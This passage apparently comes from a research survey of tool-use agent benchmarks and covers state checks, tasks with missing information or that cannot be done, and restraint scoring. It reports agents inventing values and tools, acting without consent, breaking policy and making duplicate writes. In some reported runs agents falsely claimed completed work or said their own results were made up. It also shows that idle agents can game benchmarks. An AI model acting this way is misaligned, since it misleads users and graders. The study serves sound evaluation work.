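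Two further categories of conversation temporarily withhold a tool or an argument. The model has nothing to call on the affected turn, so the reference is empty and the checker skips the turn. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that the maintainers enabled a check at the end of October 2024 on whether the model correctly made no call. They removed it eight days later and said they would instead assess whether the model could do the task once it had the missing information. The checker still skipped these turns in September 2026. A skipped turn gives no credit for asking for the missing information, although Kovalenko and Redchych describe these turns as rewarding such a request. Any write the model makes on a skipped turn stays in its copy of the services, and the next comparison may or may not expose it.

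### AppWorld: tests for collateral damage

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. The agent writes code that calls their functions. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld's 750 tasks average 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code each. A loop with a faulty condition could change many records at once, so it makes sense to test for collateral damage as well as the requested result. AppWorld tests for both with handwritten assertions about the final database.

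In one task, the user has paid for a work dinner and wants the agent to send Venmo payment requests to the coworkers who still owe their share. According to Abrich, the tests verify which database tables changed and confirm that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing payment requests. They then match each new request to an expected share by the recipient's name. The first two checks enforce the frame condition, and the third enforces the postcondition.

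To find out how well such tests work, Abrich planted errors in correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks, made up of three variants of each of 16 templates. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had removed part of the work or changed a requested value. Abrich also repeated the last write call, which added another write to the database in five of the 16 templates. The tests rejected the duplicate write in three of those five and accepted it in two.

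The dinner task was one of the two templates. The correct run sends three payment requests, and the altered run sends four, two of them to the same coworker. The tests group the new requests by receiver, so the duplicate shares an entry with the original. The tests also check that only the expected tables changed, and the altered run passes because the extra request is in one of those tables. No assertion counts the requests. In the other template, the agent could add the same song to a queue twice.

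Abrich added one assertion to each template's tests to check the number of new records. The revised tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. Abrich designed the planted errors after reading the tests' source code, so the results show where the tests had gaps but not how often agents make these errors.

A comparison with a complete goal database would have caught the fourth payment request without a separate check on the number of requests. But it can also reject differences that may not matter. Abrich also ran the revised tests on 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one run, which the revised tests also passed, the agent queued the right songs and then started playing them. Abrich classifies the playback as an unrequested change, although a user who asked for a queue of songs might welcome it. Someone writing tests by hand can decide which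 changes to tolerate, but may also permit some by accident.

### Thinkingbox: full fingerprints and selected fields

Microsoft's Thinkingbox, which dates from August 2026, applies state checks to 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and internal IT and HR. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give each task a set of hidden checks, c₁ to cₘ, which return either 0 or 1. The verdict is their product,

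V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

so one failed check fails the run. According to Li and colleagues, the checks accept any valid route but reject wrong, missing or extra effects.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. The agent has to add the guest's preference to the booking and mark the ticket as solved, with the correct resolution. The test then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the resulting database's entire contents, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. A language model then judges whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability, the only requirement the database doesn't record.

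Microsoft also shows how to check the same booking with three assertions, which test whether the booking includes the quiet-room request, whether the ticket is solved and whether its resolution is correct. Like the hash comparison, they don't require a particular sequence of tool calls.

But the two checks treat extra writes differently. If the agent also moved the guest's arrival date, the hash would change and the run would fail the hash check, but all three assertions would still hold. A task therefore rejects extra writes only if its author uses a comparison that covers them. Thinkingbox's databases are small, with 72 to 231 rows per domain, which makes it easier to specify a complete expected state.

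In 30 tasks, checks on the final reply also count toward the result. They cover required disclosures, confidentiality and whether the agent accurately reports what it did. These checks matter when an agent makes the right change but misinforms the user. If the agent reports work it never did, the state check alone is enough to fail the run.

A failed state check doesn't show what went wrong, so Li and colleagues used the trajectories to classify the failed runs. Across 14 models, an average of 2.9% of failures were runs in which the agent gathered the necessary information but made none of the required changes. Another 10.3% involved a successful write that left the wrong state. In 79.9%, the agent failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful look-up. Each run received only one label, so a run in which the agent hit an error and then never made the required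 write would be counted in the 79.9%. The 2.9% therefore probably understates how often a required write was missing.

### CRM-Agent-Bench: a contract for each task

Salesforce's *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), released in October 2026, has 555 tasks involving customer records, payments, travel bookings and other business systems. Each task has a "contract" that can combine checks on the final state with checks on the trajectory. All the checks must pass, and the grader ignores anything the contract doesn't cover.

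| Kind of check | What it requires | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions | The agent successfully makes the listed calls | 529 |
| Arguments | Calls to a given tool have the specified values | 493 |
| Order | The listed tools run in a given order | 164 |
| Reply | The agent's messages meet criteria that a language model judges | 402 |
| Expected state | Named parts of the final state have the right values | 180 |
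| Forbidden actions | The agent never attempts the listed calls | 107 |
| Forbidden arguments | No call contains the prohibited values | 31 |
| Protected state | Named parts of the final state haven't changed | 45 |

The forbidden checks resemble ToolSandbox's minefields, and they cover attempts as well as completed actions. In one task, a customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The agent has to validate the transfer, report that there isn't enough money, and transfer $50 after the customer corrects the amount. The contract specifies both final balances and forbids executing the $1,000 transfer. If the agent tried that transfer, the run would fail even if the bank's software refused it and the balances didn't change.

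In another example, a customer made a $15.50 purchase that should have earned 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded the points and logged the transaction. The simulated user then kept asking for details that the tools hadn't returned. The model replied, wrongly, that its earlier results were made up, and later ran the whole checkout again. The checks on actions, arguments, order and reply all passed, because the required calls were there, in the right order, and the agent had reported 155 points. Only the state check failed, because the repeated checkout left the customer with 310 points instead of 155.

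If that contract hadn't specified the points balance, the second payment would have gone unnoticed. CRM-Agent-Bench checks expected or protected state in only 200 of its 555 tasks. In the other 355, another check would have to catch a duplicate write. A strict order check can do this because it requires an exact sequence of calls to the tools it names, but the looser form accepts extra calls in between. The benchmark can test the frame condition through protected state, but only 8% of its tasks include it.

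The trajectory checks still catch many failures that don't show in the conversation. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined in detail, grading only the agent's replies would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

### Grading the shop runs

The table below uses the shop from the first section to show how much a state grader's result depends on what it compares. The first grader compares the whole database with a goal database. The second checks only the status of Dana's order, which should be "cancelled" in the first five runs and "pending" in the last, where the shop's rules forbid the cancellation. The third checks the status and also checks that other data hasn't changed.

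| Run | Whole database | Order status only | Status and protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No consent | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Triple look-up | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| False report | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Extra change | Fail | Pass | Fail if the delivery address is protected, otherwise pass |
| Forbidden cancellation | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three graders catch the false report, because the order is still pending despite what the agent told Dana. The extra change is harder to catch because the address belongs to the same order the agent was supposed to cancel. A rule that protected only other customers' records would miss it, so the author also has to protect the rest of Dana's order.

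The forbidden cancellation fails the status check only because the author specified that the order should remain pending. When the agent should refuse, the task requires no change, so an author who listed only required changes would have nothing to check and the run would pass.

The triple look-up passes every state check because reads don't change the database. BFCL's checker would also allow the repeats. An exact order check, which CRM-Agent-Bench supports, could reject them by requiring one look-up followed by one cancellation. But it would also fail an agent that had good reason to repeat the look-up, such as an error.

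The run without consent passes for a different reason. Dana wanted the cancellation, so the final database is correct. The audit in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found two similar τ²-bench runs, which earned the full reward although the agent had changed an address without first getting confirmation. With BFCL's scripted user, the correct run would fail because Dana would never answer the agent's question, while the run without consent would pass.

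To catch the missing consent, a grader has to check whether Dana said yes after the agent described the cancellation and before it made the call. CRM-Agent-Bench records both the messages and the calls, but its standard checks don't test for this sequence. The order check compares tool calls only with one another, and the language model that judges the agent's replies doesn't receive the tool calls.

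## How do benchmarks build requests with missing information and tasks that cannot be done?

An agent often can't make the tool call a user wants straight away. The user may have left out a detail that only they know, or the agent may first have to look something up or change a setting. In other cases, the agent lacks a tool or fact it needs and has to say so. These situations can look alike to the agent because each starts with a reasonable request. Benchmark designers create them by controlling what is missing and whether the user, a tool or nobody can supply it.

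| What is in the way | Right move | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knows a detail | Ask | Make up a value, or pick one of several possible meanings |
| A tool can supply a detail | Look it up | Guess, ask the user anyway, or give up |
| A setting blocks the call, but the agent can change it | Change it and retry | Give up, or retry before fixing the setting |
| No available tool or source can supply what the task needs | Say so | Invent a tool or a value, or silently skip that part of the task |

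Users often make underspecified requests. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined anonymised logs of real users and found that 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words). Requests this short often leave out something the agent needs, such as the date of a train journey.

When a request lacks a required value, an agent may make one up instead of asking for it. In one BFCL run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent entered the placeholder "my_token". Agents also guess when they could look something up. Lu and colleagues show GPT-4 calculating "next Friday 5PM" by adding 6 days and 16 hours to the current time, without checking what day it was. Agents can also make the opposite error of stopping too soon, which was the most common failure when Hwang and colleagues suggested the correct next tool at every turn.

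The right response to an error message can depend on which tools the agent has, so the agent has to check its tool list. Suppose a search for a shop fails because the phone's wifi is off. If the agent has a tool that turns on wifi, it should use it and search again. If the benchmark has removed that tool, the agent should tell the user what is wrong and perhaps ask them to turn on the wifi, as an agent would in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

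### Variations on a reminder

ToolSandbox creates each of the four situations by adding an obstacle to a simple request, such as the reminder described earlier. The original version gives the exact coordinates and a timestamp, a count of seconds since the start of 1970.

| Variant | What the agent must do | ToolSandbox category | Scenarios in category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "tomorrow 5PM" and names a Whole Foods on McKinley Ave | Get the current time, work out the timestamp, search for the shop, create the reminder | Canonicalization | 472 |
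| The user says only "Create a reminder" | Ask for the details | Multiple User Turn | 224 |
| The user names the time and shop, but wifi is off | Turn on wifi so that the search for the shop works | State Dependency | 192 |
| The user names the time and shop, but the agent has no tool for the current time | Say that it can't set the reminder | Insufficient Information | 224 |

Canonicalization means converting an everyday expression into the form a tool accepts. Some canonicalization scenarios don't need a lookup, since a model can turn "1B" into 1,000,000,000 by itself. Lu and colleagues also combine the changes, so a scenario can belong to several categories.

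ToolSandbox probably doesn't label any scenario as both needing clarification (Multiple User Turn) and lacking a tool (Insufficient Information). It has 584 scenarios labelled Single User Turn, 224 labelled Multiple User Turn and 224 labelled Insufficient Information, which add up to 1,032, the size of the whole benchmark. If each task has eight versions, each group of 224 contains only 28 distinct tasks.

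ToolSandbox's prompt affects how hard these scenarios are because it tells the agent not to assume values for arguments and to ask if a request is ambiguous. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent asks when told to, which may differ from what it would do without that instruction.

The simulated user's instructions matter more when a tool is missing. If the agent says it can't complete the task, the simulated user is supposed to offer any further information it has or else tell the agent to work it out with its tools. This gives another chance to an agent that gave up too early on a solvable task, but it also pushes an agent to keep trying after it has correctly refused. The simulated user ends the conversation only after five failed tries, so passing requires the agent to stand by its refusal.

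Removing a tool doesn't always make a task unsolvable, because the user may know the missing fact. A real person could tell the agent today's date, for example. The scenario without the current time stays unsolvable only if the simulated user doesn't supply the time, and its instructions forbid making up information.

The agent may also lack the tool needed to perform the action. In another scenario, the user wants to delete a contact, but the agent has only `search_contacts`. GPT-3.5 called `remove_contact`, which wasn't one of the tools it was given.

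### Missing for one turn in BFCL

Patil and colleagues say that BFCL evaluates whether models can abstain in a stateful, multi-step setting. Two categories of its multi-turn part, with 200 conversations each, test this. `miss_param` removes a required detail from one of the user's messages, and `miss_func` removes a required tool. Both supply the missing item in the next turn.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of each from a simulated car. In the `miss_param` example, the user asks the agent to fill up the car but doesn't say how much fuel to add. Qwen3-8B correctly asked for the amount in litres. In the `miss_func` example, the user asks the agent to fill the tank and start the engine, but the tool for adding fuel is missing. Qwen3-8B started the engine and said nothing about the fuel. Starting the engine may have been reasonable, but the agent should also have said that it couldn't fill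 the tank.

Zhao and colleagues assign one correct action to each category. The agent should ask for the missing information in `miss_param` tasks and refuse in `miss_func` tasks. But a single action isn't enough when a user makes two requests and the agent can carry out only one. The best reply is then to make the call for that request and refuse the other.

BFCL also restores its missing tools after a turn, whereas ToolSandbox removes them permanently. The agent has to wait, remember what it couldn't do and then do it. This tests whether an agent can resume a task, which permanent removal can't test. But no task stays unsolvable, and an agent that tries something anyway soon receives the missing tool.

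### Customers who wait for a question in τ²-bench

The airline and retail domains of τ²-bench don't have separate categories for missing information or unsolvable tasks, so Zhao and colleagues identified these tasks from the task files. Of the 164 tasks, nine have no expected action, seven in airline and two in retail. They treat refusal as the correct response in all nine.

τ²-bench doesn't usually remove tools, and the agent must instead refuse requests that company policy forbids. For example, the agent may have a working cancellation tool and a booking to cancel, but the policy doesn't allow the cancellation. An agent that breaks the policy can still cancel the booking, gets no error message, and may well please the customer.

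The count of nine also leaves out at least 16 other airline tasks in which the agent should not change the database, because their reference solutions contain only read calls. Some of these tasks probably end in refusal too, since an agent may have to look up a booking to find out that it can't change it.

Zhao and colleagues looked for tasks that require the agent to ask a question by searching the simulated users' scripts for instructions to withhold something until the agent asks. The search produced 41 candidates, and 36 remained after they checked each one against its script (8 in airline and 28 in retail). In these tasks, the agent must still make the right change or refuse once it has the answer.

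### ToolTurns and deliberately vague openings

One benchmark makes missing information the normal case. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, begin every one of their 2,620 problems with an underspecified request. They generate the problems in four steps:

1. They choose one or more groups of related tools from RapidAPI, a large collection of web services.
2. They add every other function those tools offer, which gives an average of 26.5 functions per problem.
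3. They have GPT-4o-mini write requests that sound natural, don't name any tool and leave out details the agent needs for a call.
4. GPT-4o-mini also supplies two to four concrete values for the missing details, which only the simulated user can see.

In one problem, the user has heard about a "big game" and wants to know when it is. The hidden details are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The agent has 48 functions to choose from. When the agent asks a question, the simulated user includes the relevant details in its reply without revealing everything at once. After the agent answers, the simulated user makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation, which brings the total number of scored requests in the benchmark to 7,860.

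This method produces far more clarification tasks than ToolSandbox's handwritten scenarios, but with less control. Most of the web services have no lasting state for a grader to inspect. Their responses come from a cache where possible and from a language model otherwise, and another language model judges whether the agent met each request. ToolTurns can therefore show whether an agent obtained the missing details, but it can't check a database for changes the agent shouldn't have made.

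Because every opening request is vague, an agent that always starts with a question would always make the right first move. Testing whether an agent can recognise a vague request also requires complete requests. The follow-ups provide some contrast, since the agent may already have the details it needs.

Simulated users in ToolTurns are also fairly cooperative. In some HammerBench dialogues, the agent asks for several details and the user gives only one, so the agent has to notice what is still missing. In others, the agent asks for one detail and the user volunteers several.

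### Irrelevant tools and nearly sufficient ones

Before stateful benchmarks, irrelevance detection was the usual test of whether an agent can refrain from calling a tool when it should. BFCL gives the model a request and tools that don't suit the request, and the model should make no call. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes BFCL, describes this as a test with one user request and no further conversation.

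Many of these cases are easy to recognise. If a user asks how many days remain until a holiday and the agent has tools only for sending messages and converting currencies, the tool descriptions show that neither will help. The problem is harder to notice if the agent has ToolSandbox's `search_holiday` and `timestamp_diff` but can't get the current time. It can still look up the holiday's date, but it has to recognise that it is missing the other time it needs for the calculation.

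The tools' behaviour is also unlikely to alert the agent. `timestamp_diff` can calculate an interval from a made-up time, and the answer will look normal. Lu and colleagues found that missing-tool scenarios became harder as the number of steps increased, because models got absorbed in fixing immediate errors and forgot the main goal. However, they didn't test the same requests with both kinds of toolset, so their claim that nearly sufficient tools are much harder rests mainly on this reasoning.

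Lu and colleagues report that ToolEval, the grader for the large tool-use benchmark ToolBench, uses a language model to evaluate each run and gives full credit if the model labels the task unsolvable. This is fair to an agent that had no way to succeed, but it gives an agent that invented an answer the same credit as one that explained the problem.

In When2Call, Ross and colleagues distinguish those two agents by counting a made-up answer as wrong. Each question offers four written responses: one answers directly, one calls a tool, one asks a question and one declines. The multiple-choice format makes scoring simple, and it let them use similar questions for training.

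After one kind of preference training, models improved on both When2Call and BFCL's irrelevance test, and their scores on the parts of BFCL that require a call remained competitive. But in When2Call the model chooses the best of four written responses, which is easier than writing its own. A wrong choice also has no consequences, because there is no simulated world to change.

### Making sure an unsolvable task is unsolvable

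Removing a tool makes a task impossible only if the remaining tools can't do the same job. Otherwise the benchmark may penalise an agent for finding a legitimate workaround. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that, for this reason, swapping or altering tools doesn't guarantee an unsolvable task. Their method, FeasiGen, uses successful runs to choose which tools to remove.

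They first had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, including BFCL and τ-bench. For each task, they listed the tools used in each successful run and kept those that appeared in all of them. If Sⱼ is the set of tools in successful run j, the critical tools are

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ.

Suppose one agent finds a customer by email and another by name and postcode, but both then read the order and call the exchange tool. FeasiGen removes the two critical tools, for reading orders and making exchanges, and leaves the two customer search tools.

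FeasiGen turned 2,327 original tasks into 1,036 tasks meant to be unsolvable. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94% were unsolvable. At that rate, up to about 60 of the 1,036 could still have a solution. The method can miss a solution because three agents may all take the same route when another exists. FeasiGen can also remove several tools at once, which makes the gap more obvious than in ToolSandbox's examples, where only one tool is missing.

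Cheng and colleagues report figures that are hard to reconcile. They kept a task only if all three models had solved it using the same critical tools, and 107 of the 165 τ-bench tasks qualified. But in their later test on the original tasks, GPT-5.5 solved only 19.4% of the τ-bench set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 16.4%. That test also required models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, which may explain part of the gap. Several models also gave correct answers after FeasiGen had removed the critical tools, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting to the original datasets.

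Another weakness is that an agent can do well on unsolvable tasks simply by doing very little. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing tasks. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the environment or the tools. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that chose at random without reading the task would score at most 25% on average.

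AgentAbstain has 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. A language model generated all of them, and a program ran the solvable version of each task to confirm that it worked. A second language model searched for reasons why the agent might not need to abstain. Three people reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94, 96 and 98 of them well designed.

The benchmark accepts either a question or a refusal when the agent should not proceed. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but the score then doesn't distinguish an agent that asks for a missing detail from one that wrongly says the task is impossible. The tasks also end after one user request, so an agent that asks a good question never gets to use the answer.

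### Contradictions, stale information and tasks that fail midway

Most of the tests above involve missing information or tools, and fewer involve contradictory requests. AgentAbstain has a category for conflicting constraints, one of eight categories that each contain 30 to 39 pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another category, the conflict is in the data. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but the year is 2024 in the file and 2025 in the official register.

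HammerBench includes users who change their minds, which is similar to giving contradictory instructions. Someone booking a train may correct the destination before the agent makes the call, or ask about another destination afterwards. These cases are easier to resolve because the user's latest message normally takes priority. When one message contains two incompatible instructions, the agent has no such rule and has to ask.

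Information that goes stale during a run is rarer. In AgentAbstain, only the agent's own calls can change the environment, so a fact it has looked up stays true unless it makes a call that changes it. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench are a partial exception, because the simulated user can also change the phone's settings, though often at the agent's suggestion. ToolSandbox doesn't include tools such as timers, which finish later and interrupt whatever the agent is doing, and Lu and colleagues list these among the problems they haven't addressed.

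An agent may also discover midway that a task is impossible. In 97 of AgentAbstain's pairs, the reason to abstain appears only after the agent starts using tools, for instance when an essential tool fails, but the designers set up that reason before the run. Liu and colleagues leave to future work tasks that become impossible because of outside events, such as another person cancelling a reservation while the agent is working on it. BFCL does change the available tools during a conversation, but in its missing-tool category the change makes an impossible request possible.

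An agent can also make a task impossible through its own actions. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement and left the traveller without a booking. The agents could have avoided this by checking for seats before cancelling, so the case tests planning more than adaptation to a changing world.

Outside events would also make grading difficult. Suppose another customer takes the last seat on a flight after the agent's third call. An agent that had booked a seat by then should end with a reservation, and a slower one should report that the flight is full. Both could have acted properly, but a grader with a single goal database would fail one of them.

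## How do agents score when they should not call a tool?

Lu and colleagues first ran ToolSandbox in 2024 on 13 models, and one of the weakest had the best score on the tasks that could not be completed. The table gives the models' average scores out of 100. Multiple User Turn covers underspecified requests, and Insufficient Information covers tasks with a withheld tool. The "solvable" column combines the paper's averages for the 808 scenarios outside Insufficient Information.

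| Model | Overall | Solvable | Multiple User Turn | Insufficient Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 81.6 | 74.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 77.6 | 66.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 55.9 | 37.3 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.9 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
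| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 38.1 | 30.4 | 14.6 | 65.5 |
| Hermes 2 Pro (7B) | 31.4 | 26.8 | 18.6 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Command R | 26.2 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 47.8 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 25.6 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 69.2 |
| Command R+ | 24.7 | 21.8 | 15.2 | 35.3 |

Models that do well overall mostly do well in the other categories too. GPT-4o led on tasks that need several tool calls (80.1) and on canonicalization (76.6). GPT-3.5 Turbo led on tasks that need only one call (93.4). On state dependencies, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5 and GPT-4 only 69.2, because GPT-4 often sent dependent calls in parallel.

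Models that scored higher on solvable scenarios tended to score lower on Insufficient Information, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the 13 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo came second on solvable scenarios but last on unsolvable ones. It averaged 18.5 turns on unsolvable scenarios, compared with 13.7 across the benchmark, which suggests that it often kept trying when it should have stopped.

Lu and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as evidence that the category tests reasoning well. Mistral-7B's score of 76.8 is hard to reconcile with that interpretation, because Mistral often treated a request as a programming exercise and wrote code in its reply instead of calling a tool. Gorilla could make a call but couldn't process the result. Lu and colleagues also call the weak models' high scores a side effect, since a model that rarely makes a working call rarely triggers a minefield.

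Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.2 when a tool was missing. This is hard to attribute to an inability to use tools, because it also scored 82.6 on tasks that need a single call. But it did poorly on requests where it needed to ask a question first, so it may have avoided calls without recognising what was missing.

### What an agent can earn by doing nothing

An agent that never calls a tool would fail ToolSandbox's solvable scenarios, apart from any stray partial credit, but it would never trigger a minefield. Because 224 of the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios are unsolvable, the agent could score up to 21.7 overall, three points below Command R+. Mistral-7B earned more than half its score, 16.7 of 29.8 points, on unsolvable scenarios.

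The 21.7 figure is based on the assumption that an agent can get full marks on every unsolvable scenario without calling a tool. Hwang and colleagues show that this is true in at least one scenario, where the user asks about yesterday's to-do list. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B replies that it can't access the list, calls no tool and scores 1.000. When the same model had a memory of past tool use to guide it, it made up a date, searched the reminders and scored 0.

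In other unsolvable scenarios, an agent that does nothing may miss milestones and score lower. Some of ToolSandbox's checks cover the agent's final reply, so an agent that said nothing could lose points that it would have kept by apologizing. A scenario might also expect the agent to look something up before it discovers that it can't complete the task. If there were two milestones, missing that look-up would halve the score.

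A full score doesn't mean the agent made no unnecessary calls. Hwang and colleagues found unsolvable scenarios in which the agent called an irrelevant tool and still received a full score, because the scenarios' minefields did not include that tool.

An idle agent scored higher on the original τ-bench. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the airline tasks with an agent that returned only empty responses. It succeeded on 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), compared with about 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

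The idle agent did well because the airline domain includes many requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the fare rules and explains why it can't make the change. None of these steps alters the database, so the idle agent also passes the database comparison. It passes the whole task if the agent isn't required to tell the customer any specific facts. An agent that ignored Dana's request to cancel her engraved kettle would pass in the same way.

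Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity, meaning that an agent can pass without the ability the task is supposed to test, as the empty agent did without any knowledge of airline tickets.

τ²-bench uses the same two checks for its airline tasks, so the loophole is still there. Doing nothing would leave the correct database in at least 23 of the 50 tasks, or 46%. Some of those tasks may still fail a silent agent because it has to report a fact. The retail domain is much less exposed, since Zhao and colleagues found only two tasks out of 114 with no expected action.

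The same problem affects BFCL's older irrelevance test, where the correct response is always to make no call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that models almost unable to call tools did very well on this test, and treats their scores as outliers. Among the other models, GPT-5 nano did best.

### Scoring restraint and action together

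A score for withholding tool calls when the agent should means little without a score for making them when it should. The simplest fix is to average the two. On ToolSandbox, an agent that never called a tool would then get at most 50, the average of 0 and 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B would both fall below 50, with 49.9 and 46.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro would come first with 66.1, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 64.9 and GPT-4o with 61.8.

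This comparison is rough because ToolSandbox's solvable and unsolvable scenarios aren't matched, so one group might be harder than the other. AgentAbstain provides a cleaner test by using matched pairs of tasks.

BFCL already contains such pairs, though its official score doesn't use them. Each conversation with a missing detail or tool is an altered copy of a complete one. In one incomplete version, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. *Asking Earns Nothing* pairs these conversations and scores a single decision at the turn where they differ:

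decision accuracy = ½ × [P(attempts a write call | request complete) + P(attempts no write call | something missing)].

An agent that always acts or always asks scores 50. Look-ups and logins don't count as acting, so an agent can check the account balance before it asks which shares to buy. An attempted order counts as acting even if the simulator rejects it, since the agent had already decided to place it.

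The study left out pairs in which the missing item affected only a look-up, because making no write call would be correct in both versions. It also removed eight pairs after a manual check, for example because the "missing" value appeared earlier in the conversation. That left 223 pairs. All figures in the table below are percentages, and the last column is BFCL's official score on the incomplete versions.

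| Model | Acts when complete | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

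Most of the errors are unwarranted calls. Even GPT-5.4 attempted a write on 22% of the turns where it lacked something it needed, and the other models did so on 33% to 48%. GPT-5.4's lead is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the top six models overlap and each model attempted each conversation only once.

All seven models scored lower when a tool was missing than when a detail was missing. Qwen3.8-Max scored 74.6 and 82.2, respectively. A request with a missing detail is visibly incomplete, but when a tool is missing, the request looks complete and the model has to check its tool list to find the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar difference in general-purpose models, which readily asked for missing details but rarely refused when a tool was missing.

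Some of the apparent errors are debatable. In 27 pairs, the incomplete request also included something the agent could properly do, such as engaging the parking brake when only the tool for locking the doors was missing. Agents also sometimes found a legitimate way around a missing tool, such as copying a file and deleting the original when they couldn't move it. Giving credit for both kinds of action raises the scores by roughly three to five points and leaves GPT-5.4 first.

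An agent can also avoid calling a tool but give a reply that isn't useful. To check for this, the study used a language model to classify the replies. It classified 86.5% as asking for the missing information or reporting that the tool was unavailable. In another 5%, the agent carried on as if it had done the work or knew the missing value. The table counts those replies as restraint, even though they are unlikely to help a user.

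### Why the official BFCL score points the other way

GPT-5.4 has the best decision accuracy but ranks sixth out of seven on the official score. BFCL leaves the turn with the missing item out of that score, so the score depends on the rest of the conversation, where caution can lower it. On later turns, GPT-5.4 sometimes repeated what it needed or declined again, and it failed those turns because it made no call.

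*Asking Earns Nothing* tested the effect of caution with two short additions to the prompt. One instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing. Its rate of acting on complete requests rose from 83.4% to 97.8%, but its rate of holding back fell from 78.0% to 65.9%. Decision accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. The official score, however, rose by 13.5 points on conversations with a missing detail, 16.0 on those with a missing tool and 23.5 on the complete versions.

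The other prompt addition instructed gemma-4-31B-it to check that it had everything it needed before changing anything. The model refrained from acting on 70.9% of incomplete requests, up from 59.2%, and still acted on 95.1% of complete ones. Decision accuracy improved by 4.5 points, but the official score barely changed on conversations with a missing detail and fell in the other three categories. A developer choosing prompts by official score would therefore reject this one, even though it improved the agent's judgement.

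This also makes training results harder to interpret. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a small model's score on BFCL's missing-detail conversations from 15.5% to 22.5%, and attributes the gain partly to the model asking for information instead of inventing it. But the official checker never gives credit for asking. The model's score on complete conversations also rose, from 26.0% to 35.5%, so it may just have improved on the other turns.

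The same fine-tuning made the model worse at declining to call a tool, so learning to ask for a missing detail evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise an unsuitable tool. The model called a function on 134 of BFCL's irrelevance prompts, where it should have made no call. In its training data, a request that matched a tool's topic always led to a call. A version trained to decline learned to do so when a tool was absent, but this didn't help on BFCL, where there is always a function with a plausible name.

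### Asking permission and asking for help

An agent may have every detail and tool it needs and still have to wait for the user's consent. BFCL normally can't test this because its user never answers. Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user. When the agent proposes a destructive call, this user either agrees or says no and repeats the original request.

When a user answered their questions, the models that asked scored up to four points higher, while the other models' scores did not improve. The gains came from questions about missing details. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six while getting the user's confirmation for every such call. Models had little reason to ask for it, since BFCL's tool descriptions don't mention which calls delete data, send messages or spend money. However, labelling those calls made no measurable difference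 for any of the eight models tested.

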